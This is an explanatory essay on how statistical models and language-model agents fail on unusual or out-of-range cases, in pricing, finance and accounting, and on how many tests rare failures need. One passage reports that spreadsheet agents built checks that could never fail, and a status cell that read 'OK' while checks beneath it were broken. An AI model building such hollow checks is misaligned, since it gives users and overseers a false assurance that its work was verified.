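Xu and colleagues also proved when a network of this type extrapolates correctly. The true relationship has to be linear, and the training data have to cover every direction from the origin. Their networks failed on squares, square roots and cosines. They link the need for coverage to shortcuts. If camels appear only in deserts, the data lack a direction, and the same is true if all the boathouses stand on one expensive lake. Replacing the ReLU doesn't necessarily help. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, report that a network of GELUs, a smoother relative of the ReLU, also predicted poorly beyond both ends of its data, although a single GELU flattens out on one side.

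Missing data also makes mansions hard to price. *Unveiling Location-Specific Price Drivers* (2025) notes that luxury homes vary widely and have unique features that structured datasets often leave out. Even a model with the right curve for floor area would miss the value of a ballroom that isn't in its data.

A classifier that extrapolates in straight lines can also become very confident. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input, multiplying all the features by a large enough number brings a ReLU classifier's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. Suppose a credit model gives even odds of repayment to a borrower at the top of the income range in its training data, and each further $100,000 adds 0.5 to the logarithm of the odds. An applicant with $2 million more income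 gets odds of about 22,000 to 1. A check based only on the model's confidence would not flag this applicant. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover photographs, whose pixel values are bounded, but incomes and floor areas come much closer to meeting that condition.

There is also evidence that neural networks can fail predictably on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text datasets, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The outputs mostly drifted towards a constant, the best single answer the network could give without seeing the input. This apparently happens because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so the fixed numbers added at each layer determine the output. For a classifier, this failure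 is cautious because the constant is a spread of probabilities over the classes.

This drift toward a constant is less reassuring when a network predicts prices. With squared error, the constant is the average price, so if the average home costs $500,000, a network that fully reverted to it would undervalue a mansion worth about $8 million by 94%. Kang and colleagues found exceptions to the drift and don't claim to know when it will occur. They also ran their tests on pictures and text, where an unfamiliar input is usually a strange combination of ordinary values, whereas the theorems concern extremely large values. A row in a table of homes can be unfamiliar in either way.

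### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once on a huge number of tables and then apply to new tables without further training. The best known is TabPFN. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) describes how its developers generate artificial tables from random cause-and-effect models and train the network to fill in missing values. To price a home, a user gives it past sales together with the new home's features, much as one might put worked examples into a chatbot's prompt. The network's parameters do not change. It returns a distribution of possible prices, and the spread can indicate how uncertain the estimate is.

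A model like this could in principle recognise a rule in the rows and apply it to larger numbers. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models do this, using 114 computations with no randomness. The computations came from 100 school-level word problems in the GSM8K collection and 14 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5, a language model, turned each problem into two programs, one to generate inputs and one to compute the answer. The researchers kept a pair only if it reproduced the published answer to the original problem, then generated 2,048 rows from each pair they kept.

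Their illustration is a pricing rule. An item has a base price p, a discount d and a tax rate t, and the total is

p × (1 − d) × (1 + t)

An item priced at $125 with a 20% discount and 8% tax costs $108. The model is trained on rows of such examples, such as a $200 item with a 15% discount and 10% tax that costs $187, but it is never given the formula. A high enough base price gives a total larger than any in the table, though the formula stays the same.

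In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues used 128 rows per task. They held back a random fifth of the rows for the ordinary test. For the out-of-distribution test, they sorted the rows by answer and held back the top fifth, leaving 102 rows with smaller answers for training. In the school-level tasks, 96.2% of the held-back answers were larger than every training answer, but 82.3% of the held-back rows had all their main inputs within the training range. The test therefore mostly measures how well models predict outputs beyond the training range from inputs within it, as when individually ordinary features combine to make a home exceptionally expensive. A prediction counts as exact if it is right after rounding to a whole number.

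The table gives results for the 100 school-level tasks. The last column counts the tasks in which a method got every out-of-range answer right.

| Method | Exact answers, random fifth | Exact answers, top fifth | Median R², top fifth | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 | 2 |
| LightGBM | 5.2% | 0.2% | −3.35 | 0 |
| Random forest | 4.6% | 0.0% | −4.30 | 0 |
| Always the largest training answer | 1.0% | 3.9% | −1.67 | 1 |
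| Quadratic formula | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 | 34 |
| Symbolic regression (PySR) | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 | 72 |

TabPFN's median R² on the random fifth was 0.999. It was the best of the nine tabular methods in the study and the only one with a positive median R² on the top fifth, so it did follow the trend upwards. But it got no out-of-range answer right in 70 of the 100 tasks. Tree models did worse than a rule that always returns the largest training answer. Cheng and colleagues say that no tree ensemble can exceed that answer. This is strictly true only of forests, but the boosted trees did no better in practice.

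More training data helped much more within the range of that data than beyond it. With all 2,048 rows, TabPFN's share of exact answers rose from 39.5% to 62.0% on the random fifth, but only from 7.8% to 8.2% on the top fifth.

Symbolic regression searches for a formula instead of fitting a flexible surface. PySR, the program in the study, tries combinations of addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, rounding down and absolute value, and keeps the one that fits best. It solved 72 tasks from the same 102 rows, so those rows usually contained enough information to find the rule. The comparison slightly favors PySR, because it received only the main inputs, while the tabular methods also got dozens of derived columns, such as logarithms and remainders. Its success also depends on the rule being simple enough to find. On the competition problems, PySR got 15.7% of out-of-range answers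 right, and no method did better than 18.3%.

The language model GPT-OSS-120B read the same rows as text and got 39.2% right across the 87 school-level tasks that had a score. It usually got either all of a task's out-of-range answers right or none of them.

### How a high R² hides wrong answers

R² compares the squared errors with the spread of the true values:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance of the true values)

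A model can have a high R² without getting any answer exactly right. If a set of invoices has a standard deviation of $100 and a model overstates every total by $1, its R² is 1 − 1/10,000, or 0.9999. The typical error is √(1 − R²) standard deviations, so it is a tenth of a standard deviation at an R² of 0.99 and about half at 0.76. In TabularMath, TabPFN had an R² above 0.8 on the top fifth in 42 tasks, but in 33 of those it got fewer than 20% of the answers exactly right. House prices vary so widely that a model can have a high R² and still make large errors. On Cook County's test sales, LightGBM had an R² of 0.894 and an average error of 21.2% of the sale price.

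The 7.8% score would be a misleading summary of how useful TabPFN is for valuing homes, because a house has no exact price and nobody minds if a valuation is a dollar out. But TabPFN's errors beyond the range were large. Its typical absolute error rose from 0.014 to 0.444 standard deviations of the training answers, about 32 times as much. If the training prices had a standard deviation of $400,000, the typical error would rise from $5,600 to about $178,000. The percentage errors grew by less than that, because the true answers were larger too. The median R², which gives no special credit for exactness, fell to 0.28 on the top fifth when the model had all 2,048 rows. Cheng and colleagues also count how many answers fall within 5% of the truth, which is closer to what a valuer would want, but only for the formula-based methods (86.2% for PySR).

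Noise weakens the case for symbolic regression more than it weakens the case against TabPFN. Real sale prices depend on unrecorded factors such as people's moods, the timing of the sale and the condition of the roof, which make an exact formula much harder to find than it is with error-free data.

*Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data* (Reiter, Cornet and colleagues, 2026) tests TabPFN on real measurements, estimating properties such as moisture or protein content from the light that samples reflect or absorb. Across 54 datasets, TabPFN had the best average rank of the methods tried, provided the researchers first chose a suitable way to clean the signal. In 23 datasets, some test samples had values outside the training range. On those samples, every other method did worse relative to partial least squares, an old and simple linear technique.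 TabPFN remained among the closest to it but lost most of its advantage.

Some amounts, such as tax due, invoice totals and loan interest, can be calculated exactly from a rule. A model that learns only an approximation of the rule will be wrong on the largest amounts, where the data are thinnest, so it is better to program the rule when it is known. Company accounts contain many such totals, and language models make their own kinds of errors on them.

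### Data from a different population

A model can also meet a new population whose individual values look familiar, as when a lender expands into another market. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models, including four versions of TabPFN, on three datasets with a planned shift. In one, the task is to predict who will repay a home equity line of credit (HELOC), a loan secured on the borrower's house. The share who repay differs between the training group and the shifted group. The other two cover lead in children's blood, with a shift in household poverty, and voter turnout, with the southern United States held back from training.

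The researchers scored the models by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case (such as a borrower who repaid) above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060 between ordinary and shifted test data. The drops were largest for the lead data, smaller for HELOC and smallest for turnout. On HELOC, the models scored only 0.70 to 0.74 even on ordinary data.

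These losses are small compared with the collapse in TabularMath. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since a yes-or-no question has no answers outside the training range.

Models that did better on ordinary data tended to do better on shifted data, a pattern also seen in image classifiers and known as "accuracy on the line". This pattern held only loosely on HELOC. Two versions of TabICL had middling scores on ordinary applicants but the best scores on shifted ones, so a lender who chose a model by its score on ordinary applicants would have passed over both. Mitra, another of the nine models, had the largest drop.

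The study is small, with three datasets and no turnout results for two of the models because they needed too much memory. For HELOC, the models had 2,220 training rows and only 278 ordinary test rows. If those 278 were split evenly between people who repaid and people who didn't, chance alone would move a score of 0.72 by about 0.03 either way, and by more if the split were uneven. That is half the largest drop in the study, and repeating the runs with five random seeds, as the researchers did, does not reduce it. The researchers write that every model got worse under every shift, but some of the drops in their comparison by type of pretraining are below zero, so a few models improved slightly.

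ROC-AUC measures only the order in which a model ranks applicants, so it doesn't change if every estimated risk is too low by the same factor. But lenders use the estimated risks themselves to set interest rates and reserves. If defaults are more common in the new population, a model can rank applicants as well as before and still underestimate how many will default.

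## Language models as financial estimators

The models described so far estimate an amount from rows of past cases. A language model can work from documents instead. A user asks a question in ordinary words, often with a company's accounts attached, and the model writes an answer that contains a figure.

To estimate a financial figure, a language model has to find the right document, pick the right line and period, choose a formula and do the arithmetic. Suppose it gets each of the four steps right 98% of the time, and that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others. It gets all four right about 92% of the time. If something unusual about a company lowers one step to 50%, the figure is right only 47% of the time, but it looks no different from the model's other figures. Real tasks often have many more steps. According to *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language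 Models* (2026), models do well on basic calculations, but their accuracy drops noticeably as the chain of reasoning gets longer, because early errors compound.

### Finding the right company

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. Both work for the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked the current version of each chatbot to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index by how likely they were to beat the market. Their more detailed prompt asked for twelve measures per company, such as the ratio of share price to earnings.

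In one case, a chatbot assessed Amadeus IT Group, the Spanish travel technology company in the index, using the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG, a German staffing firm. Searching by name usually works because most company names lead to only one set of accounts. When it fails like this, the output contains no sign of the mistake, because the figures are real and the arithmetic may be correct.

Other errors also depended on particular features of a company. One chatbot added debt in dollars to a market value in euros, which can happen only with a company that reports in more than one currency. Another replaced missing earnings with zero. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk list 22 kinds of error but give no error rates because, they say, rates depend heavily on the prompt and the model.

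The scores had some value despite the errors. The researchers simulated buying the five highest-scored shares each month and betting against the five lowest. With the detailed prompt, this strategy beat the index by an average of 2.2% a month, and by 3.0% when a person corrected the chatbots' mistakes. But the trial lasted only ten months, and ChatGPT's accuracy in predicting whether companies would beat the index ranged from 34% in its worst month to 71% in its best.

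### Picking the line and the period

Company accounts mix figures that cover different periods. A nine-month report gives sales since January, so the third quarter's sales are the nine-month figure minus the six-month figure. The total for the last twelve months takes three reports:

last 12 months = this year so far + last full year − the same months of last year

For one company, selling expenses in the twelve months to June 2025 were 2.79 + 4.96 − 2.24 = 5.51 million yuan. When the latest report is an annual one, the figure can be read directly from a column.

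Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, built a test of such questions from the accounts of 829 listed Chinese companies. Each question comes with financial statements averaging about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), including figures for irrelevant periods. Of the 640 final test questions, 483 require one figure and 157 require a whole table. The accompanying table shows the percentage of questions that each of four leading models answered correctly, with and without the formula in the prompt. Stronger models have come out since.

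| Model | One figure, formula given | One figure, no formula | Whole table, formulas given | Whole table, no formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5% | 58.2% | 72.8% | 34.0% |

In one table, Gemini had to calculate the percentage change in a company's net assets over a year. This requires the balance on the same date a year earlier, which was in a different report. Gemini used the column next to the current balance, which shows the balance at the start of the calendar year, and answered −3.25% instead of −4.22%. That column gives the right answer in an annual report, where the two dates are the same, but not in a report from partway through the year.

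When Tong and colleagues had asked Gemini for the same kinds of figure one at a time, it answered every question correctly. They conclude that producing a table reduces a model's capacity to reason. But the single questions were about other companies, so Gemini might have made the same mistake on this company even if it had not been asked for a table.

The scores are also weak evidence for the conclusion drawn from them, because a table counts as right only if every value in it is right. Tables in the dataset average 7.75 values. If Gemini had got each value right 79.6% of the time, independently of the others, it would have completed only about 17% of the tables correctly, but it completed 70.7%. The comparison is rough because errors within a table tend to occur together, but it gives no reason to think that tables made Gemini less accurate on each value.

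### Choosing the formula and doing the arithmetic

Leaving out the formulas lowered scores far more, roughly halving them on tables. Tong and colleagues report that models often fell back on simpler formulas. To calculate one company's return on assets, a model divided profit by the assets at the end of the period instead of the average of the start and the end. It got 1.208% instead of 1.217%, a trivial difference because the company's assets had barely changed. If a merger had tripled them, the same simplification would have made the return a third too low. In another case, a model left out impairment losses, which are write-downs of assets that have lost value. This makes no difference for a company without write-downs, but here it gave a ratio of 129.8% instead of 94.1%.

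Scale errors can be much larger. For another company, a smaller model (about 35 billion parameters) picked the right lines but misplaced the decimal point when converting the amounts to units of ten thousand yuan, so all three of its figures for 2022 were about a tenth of the correct size.

The answer key may not be fully reliable. Three experts checked the test questions, and on 171 of the 655 they verified, one expert disagreed with the other two. In a worked example in the paper, the three listed expenses total 3,918.49, but the official answer is 3,606.24, and the paper gives no adjustment that would explain the difference.

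Tong and colleagues' explanations of model errors need checking too. When asked for one company's growth in quarterly gross profit, a model answered 202.25% instead of 58.49%. They think it compared the quarter with nine months of the previous year's profit, but that would have understated growth. Elsewhere in the paper, 202.25% is the correct growth in operating profit for the same company and quarter, so the model probably used the figure from the wrong line.

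### When the question lacks information

Sometimes a model should decline to give a figure. Tong and colleagues asked models for one company's fourth-quarter cash flow growth but supplied only its annual report, whose figures cannot be split into quarters. A model that used the annual figures instead would have reported growth of about 2,200%.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *RealFin* with 1,178 exam-style questions, in English for investment analysts and in Chinese for accountants. They made another 842 questions by removing something the answer depends on, such as the accounting standard or the valuation method. The altered questions still read naturally. One asks how far a bond's yield will probably fall but no longer gives enough information to work it out. GPT-5.1-mini chose 0.25 percentage points, the answer in the key, and gave its confidence as 85.

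Removing information from the questions raised the scores in English. Five general-purpose models (GPT-5.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Max) averaged 77.9% on the complete questions and 88.4% on the incomplete ones. A match with the answer key on an incomplete question shows only that the model's answer relied on the same assumption as the key.

Dai and colleagues then replaced the keyed answer with "none of the above". The same five models chose that option only 65.5% of the time in English and 39.6% in Chinese. On the bond question, GPT-5.1-mini replied that it couldn't answer but still chose 20. The researchers did not test this change on the complete questions, so part of the fall may reflect a general tendency to avoid "none of the above".

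A model can also choose that option without identifying why it is right. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose it in 89.1% of the English questions, with an average stated confidence of 95.7%, but identified the missing information in only 20.7%. Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, had the highest identification rate of the eight models compared, at 42.5%.

A model that fills gaps with the most common assumption will be right for most users but wrong for one whose company follows a different accounting standard, and that user may not know the model assumed anything. All five general-purpose models have stronger successors, and Dai and colleagues did not test how models behave when they can ask the user questions.

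### Whether a second model could catch the errors

One possible safeguard is to have another model review the figures. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested this on 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese, that contain 4,123 errors. GPT-4o planted the errors, following patterns that experts had seen in real documents, and five experts then filtered them. About 43% are general mistakes, such as impossible dates. About 30% require financial knowledge to spot, such as the wrong name for a ratio. The remaining 27% require reasoning across the document, such as growth of 10.9% in the text but 5.7% in a table.

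People make these errors too. He et al. found 187 errors in 50 real documents. Only 18% were reasoning errors, which were also the type the models were worst at spotting.

GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, found 57% of the reasoning errors, while human reviewers found 44%. But only 28% of its warnings about such errors were correct, compared with 85% of the reviewers' warnings. The test may have favoured GPT-4o, which wrote the errors. Much stronger models have come out since.

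### Keeping books for a year

Mistakes in bookkeeping carry over, because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. In 2025, the research team Penrose had language models keep a real software company's books for one year and compared the results with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars, later in the year. A 1% error every month in the same direction would compound to only 12.7% over twelve months, so their monthly errors must have grown.

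*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such errors in accounting problems where models had to record who had paid for what in a group. The most common error was leaving out a payment, but models also recorded payments twice and invented new ones. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a payment for a "sandwich", a word that did not appear in the conversation.

A check on the first month would have caught almost none of this. Penrose's experiment covered one company, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

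### Whether stronger models remove the problem

Optimists expect newer models to fix many of these failures and calculation tools to remove most of the rest. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk saw arithmetic improve and invented figures become rarer over their ten months, though errors of every kind still occurred at the end. The best models may already match people on routine work, though the two tests described here both come from software vendors. Digits, which sells accounting software, had models and outsourced accountants classify the same 2,000 transactions, and published the results as *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*. ERP News reports accuracy above 90% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but much lower accuracy on the month-end close, when an accountant has to reconcile everything.

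Sceptics reply that average scores can rise quickly while models stay unreliable on unusual cases. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises benchmarks for failing to measure how much a model's answers vary and how prone it is to catastrophic errors. Deleting a company's database is a far worse mistake than misspelling a command. Average scores also combine very different abilities. In Guo, Zhang and colleagues' *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 61.5% across nine kinds of financial task, but its scores for each kind ranged from 18.8% to 90.8%.

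The best recent evidence comes from *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 20 agents, or language models that can operate software over many steps, on 101 financial modelling tasks. Each agent had to build a spreadsheet from scratch. The agents included versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both of which already have newer releases. The best agents solved most of the easy tasks, but the top score for correct calculations was 59% on tasks of medium difficulty or harder and 45% on the hard ones.

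These scores understate how often individual answers were right, since a task counted only if every answer was. One task, a daily forecast of a company's accounts over ten years, has 130 questions. An agent that got each answer right 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, would still fail it about half the time. Only one agent, a version of Fable 5.1, got all 130 right. On one question, seven others gave the company's total share capital, 933.6 million, instead of the cash flow from it, 26.4 million, making their answer about 35 times too large.

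The agents made these errors even though the spreadsheet did the arithmetic in every task. Poeltl and colleagues attributed 44% of the failures to misread instructions, as when an agent paid a full monthly salary twice a month, and another 28% to poor professional judgement. These two causes made up 85% of failures among the 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, compared with 52% among the eight weaker agents. The researchers conclude that stronger agents make far fewer errors in building a spreadsheet but no fewer errors of reading or judgement.

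That conclusion supports the sceptics, but the method may exaggerate it. The shares add up to 100%, so each failed attempt was apparently counted under only one cause. If a weak agent misread the instructions and also delivered a broken file, the misreading may not have been counted. Stronger agents may therefore have improved at reading instructions more than the figures show.

The tasks were also hard rather than rare, and a hard task can be typical of its kind. Settling the matter would require testing successive generations of models on a fixed set of unusual cases and recording the size of each error. Neither view has that evidence. A test from July 2026 comes closer to measuring reliability. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 accounting tasks at ten simulated companies. Claude Fable 5 led, meeting 56.4% of the experts' criteria on a typical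 attempt, but Mercor considers the main result to be that models rarely succeeded consistently.

The newest agents still fail silently. Many added checks to their spreadsheets, but the checks often could not fail. GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which an average always does. In dozens of workbooks from several agents, the overall status cell could show "OK" while some of the checks beneath it were broken. In one, the formula counted cells that read "FAIL" but ignored cells with an error message.

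## What a test set can show about rare failures

A developer who knows the right answers can catch silent failures by comparing the model's outputs with those answers. But the number of test cases limits how rare a failure this comparison can rule out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the cases it will meet, and that each test case is an independent random draw from those cases. The chance that the model gets one case right is 1 − p, so the chance that it gets all n test cases right is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5%, statisticians conventionally treat p as too high to fit a clean result. The highest p that still fits solves

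(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million. If the model fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so getting it below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials.

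The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of 3%.

The 95% confidence level means that a model whose failure rate was at the bound would get through the test without a failure only 5% of the time. The probability that the failure rate is below the bound also depends on how likely failures seemed before the test, so it need not be 95%.

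The upper bound is also not a best guess of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. Suppose a lender's old valuation model fails badly on 0.8% of homes, and a new one has had no bad failures in 300 trials. The new model's bound is 1%, so a lender who treated the bound as the failure rate would keep the old model. But a model that failed badly on 0.8% of homes would have no bad failures in 300 trials only 9% of the time, so the new one is probably better. The paper recommends combining the test result with whatever else is known about the failure rate. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends on an arbitrary choice of starting assumption. Two standard "neutral" assumptions give the new model expected failure rates of about 1 in 300 and 1 in 600.

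Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a test with no failures should change a belief about a model's failure rate. AdvBench, a public safety test for language models, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate would pass them all 77% of the time. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a 44% chance after a perfect score. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would cut the chance of the higher one from 50% to about 7%. Kaur concludes that such tests are informative about common failures but far from adequate for very rare ones.

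### Kinds of case that the test set misses

A test set can also contain no example at all of the kind of case that causes trouble. If a kind makes up 1 in 10,000 cases, the chance that a test set of 5,000 has none is

(1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

In a million uses, the same kind turns up about 100 times. Among Zillow's 116 million estimates, it would account for 11,600.

About 30% of such test sets would contain exactly one example. One home barely changes the average error, so a developer would have to look at the largest errors individually to notice a failure on it. By the same calculation as the rule of three, the developer would need 30,000 test cases for a 95% chance of at least one example. They would need 300,000 to collect about 30 examples, enough to roughly measure the model's error on that kind of home.

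Suppose there are 1,000 such kinds, which together make up a tenth of all cases. A test set of 5,000 would miss about 607 of them, so about 6.1% of later cases would be of a kind the test had not covered. The developer cannot observe that figure, but can estimate it with Turing's rule, which divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the test set by the size of the test set. Here that is about 303/5,000, or 6.1%.

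### Deciding when to stop testing

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. They focus on unseen failures because a developer can often fix a failure that has already appeared or plan for it to recur.

Repeating a test until the result looks good is risky because a faulty model can pass by chance. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 cases, and after each failed run of 30,000 trials the developer applies a fix that does nothing and starts a new run. Each run has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance of at least one such run in five attempts is 23%.

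Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using an imaginary gambler to test whether new kinds of failure still turn up in at least 1% of trials. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on every trial that no new kind will appear, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. At the largest stake the method allows, each trial without a new kind multiplies the money by 1.01, and each new kind multiplies it by 0.01. If the rate stays at 1% or more, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The developer can therefore check the total after every trial and stop once it reaches $20.

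With that single stake, the money reaches $20 after about 300 trials without a new kind of failure, similar to the rule of three. The actual method spreads the money over many stakes and starting times because new kinds are more common early in testing, so it needs more trials. On a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, it gave tighter bounds than two simpler methods based on Turing's rule, one of which was not valid for repeated checking. The bound covers only the probability of a new kind of failure, so a new kind that costs $100 counts the same as one that costs $1 million.

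### Trials that repeat one another

These calculations all assume independent trials. Suppose a developer tests a language model on 30,000 questions about house prices, written by describing each of 100 homes in 300 ways. If success depends mainly on the home, the test amounts to about 100 trials. Seeing no failures would then bound the failure rate at 3% rather than 1 in 10,000.

Repeating a question is still useful, because a language model can give a different answer each time. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four models about 90 safety prompts, running each prompt first three times and then 100 times. For every model, a smaller share of prompts had no failures in 100 answers than in three. Occasional failures on some prompts would produce this pattern. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance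 of producing no failures in three answers, but only a 13% chance in 100.

Broadwater then forecasts the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers 1.26% of the time on prompts from a safety test, or about 1,260 per 100,000 uses. This forecast applies only to similar prompts, and ordinary users would probably see far fewer harmful answers. Broadwater also cautions that correlation between answers would make the uncertainty larger than the formulas give.

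Correlation also limits what a second model can add as a check. Suppose an estimate goes wrong only if a valuation model and its checker both fail, and neither has failed in 3,000 trials. The rule of three bounds each model's failure rate at 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the bounds to get 1 in a million would assume that the models fail independently, but both may fail on the same houseboats. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, describes a bound that allows for any amount of correlation. It pools the 6,000 trials and gives 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000.

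### Checking a bank's loss limit

Bank regulators have used a test of this type since the 1990s. Many banks use models to estimate each day the loss that their trading should exceed only 1% of the time, called the one-day 99% value-at-risk. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank regulation, supervisors count the breaches, or days when the loss exceeded this estimate, over the last 250 trading days. An accurate model has 2.5 breaches on average. A bank with up to four is in the green zone and normally faces no penalty. A bank with five to nine is in the amber zone and has to hold more capital. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, and the supervisor raises the requirement further or may forbid the model.

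Now suppose a model has breaches on 2% of days, twice the permitted rate. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k breaches is

C(250, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For k from zero to four, this gives 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, which add up to 43.9%. The model would therefore pass about 44% of the time. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the same figure in a table of such probabilities, from which the following results come.

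| Real breach rate | Green (0–4 breaches) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Moving the line between green and amber would not solve the problem. If three breaches were enough to fail, a model with a 2% breach rate would pass only 12.2% of the time, but an accurate model would fail 45.7% of the time. The Basel Committee introduced the amber zone because no single threshold keeps both kinds of mistake rare. In the original version of the rules, *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), the Committee acknowledged that such tests are "limited in their power" but preferred them to a purely judgmental standard.

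More data would help, but a supervisor would need about 1,500 trading days, or six years, to distinguish a 1% breach rate from a 2% one with about a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. The bank's trading would probably have changed by then.

If daily results follow a normal distribution, a loss limit exceeded 3% of the time is 1.88 standard deviations, while a correct 1% limit is 2.33, nearly 25% higher. The gap can be larger in real markets, where extreme days are more common than the normal distribution predicts.

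The number of breaches also reveals little about their size. A brittle model whose estimates are accurate on ordinary days but far too low in a crisis would usually stay in the green zone in a year without a crisis. The 1996 document tells supervisors to worry more about losses far beyond the limit, but the standard increases in capital depend only on the number of breaches. The document also notes that when markets change abruptly, an accurate model may have many breaches in a short time for a single reason, so the assumption that days are independent fails when it matters most.

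### Extending a line through near-failures

A test can provide more information if it records how close the model came to failing on each case, as well as whether it failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such scores to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

One method is to give each input a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing, then plot the ten highest scores in the test set against the logarithm of their rarity. In a test set of 1,000, the highest score has a rarity of about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest about 1 in 100. The last step is to fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to rarer inputs.

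Suppose 1 input in 100 scores at least 1.5 and 1 in 1,000 scores at least 2.0. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score. One in a million is three more tenfold increases, so the forecast is 2.0 + 3 × 0.5, or 3.5. That is roughly the worst score to expect for a model that will handle a million inputs.

The score in the paper is −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that the model produces the unwanted output for a given input. Scores of 1.5, 2.0 and 3.5 correspond to probabilities of 80%, 87% and 97%, so a model with these scores would already be failing in the test. The method is more useful when the scores are lower. If the scores at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are −2.0 and −1.5, the probabilities are 0.06% and 1.1%, and a developer who tries each of 1,000 inputs once will probably see no failure. Extending the same slope to 1 in a million gives a score of 0, or a probability of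 37%.

Small probabilities can also add up without any extreme input. If each of 100,000 inputs has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the unwanted output, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their main method mostly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the actual one 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

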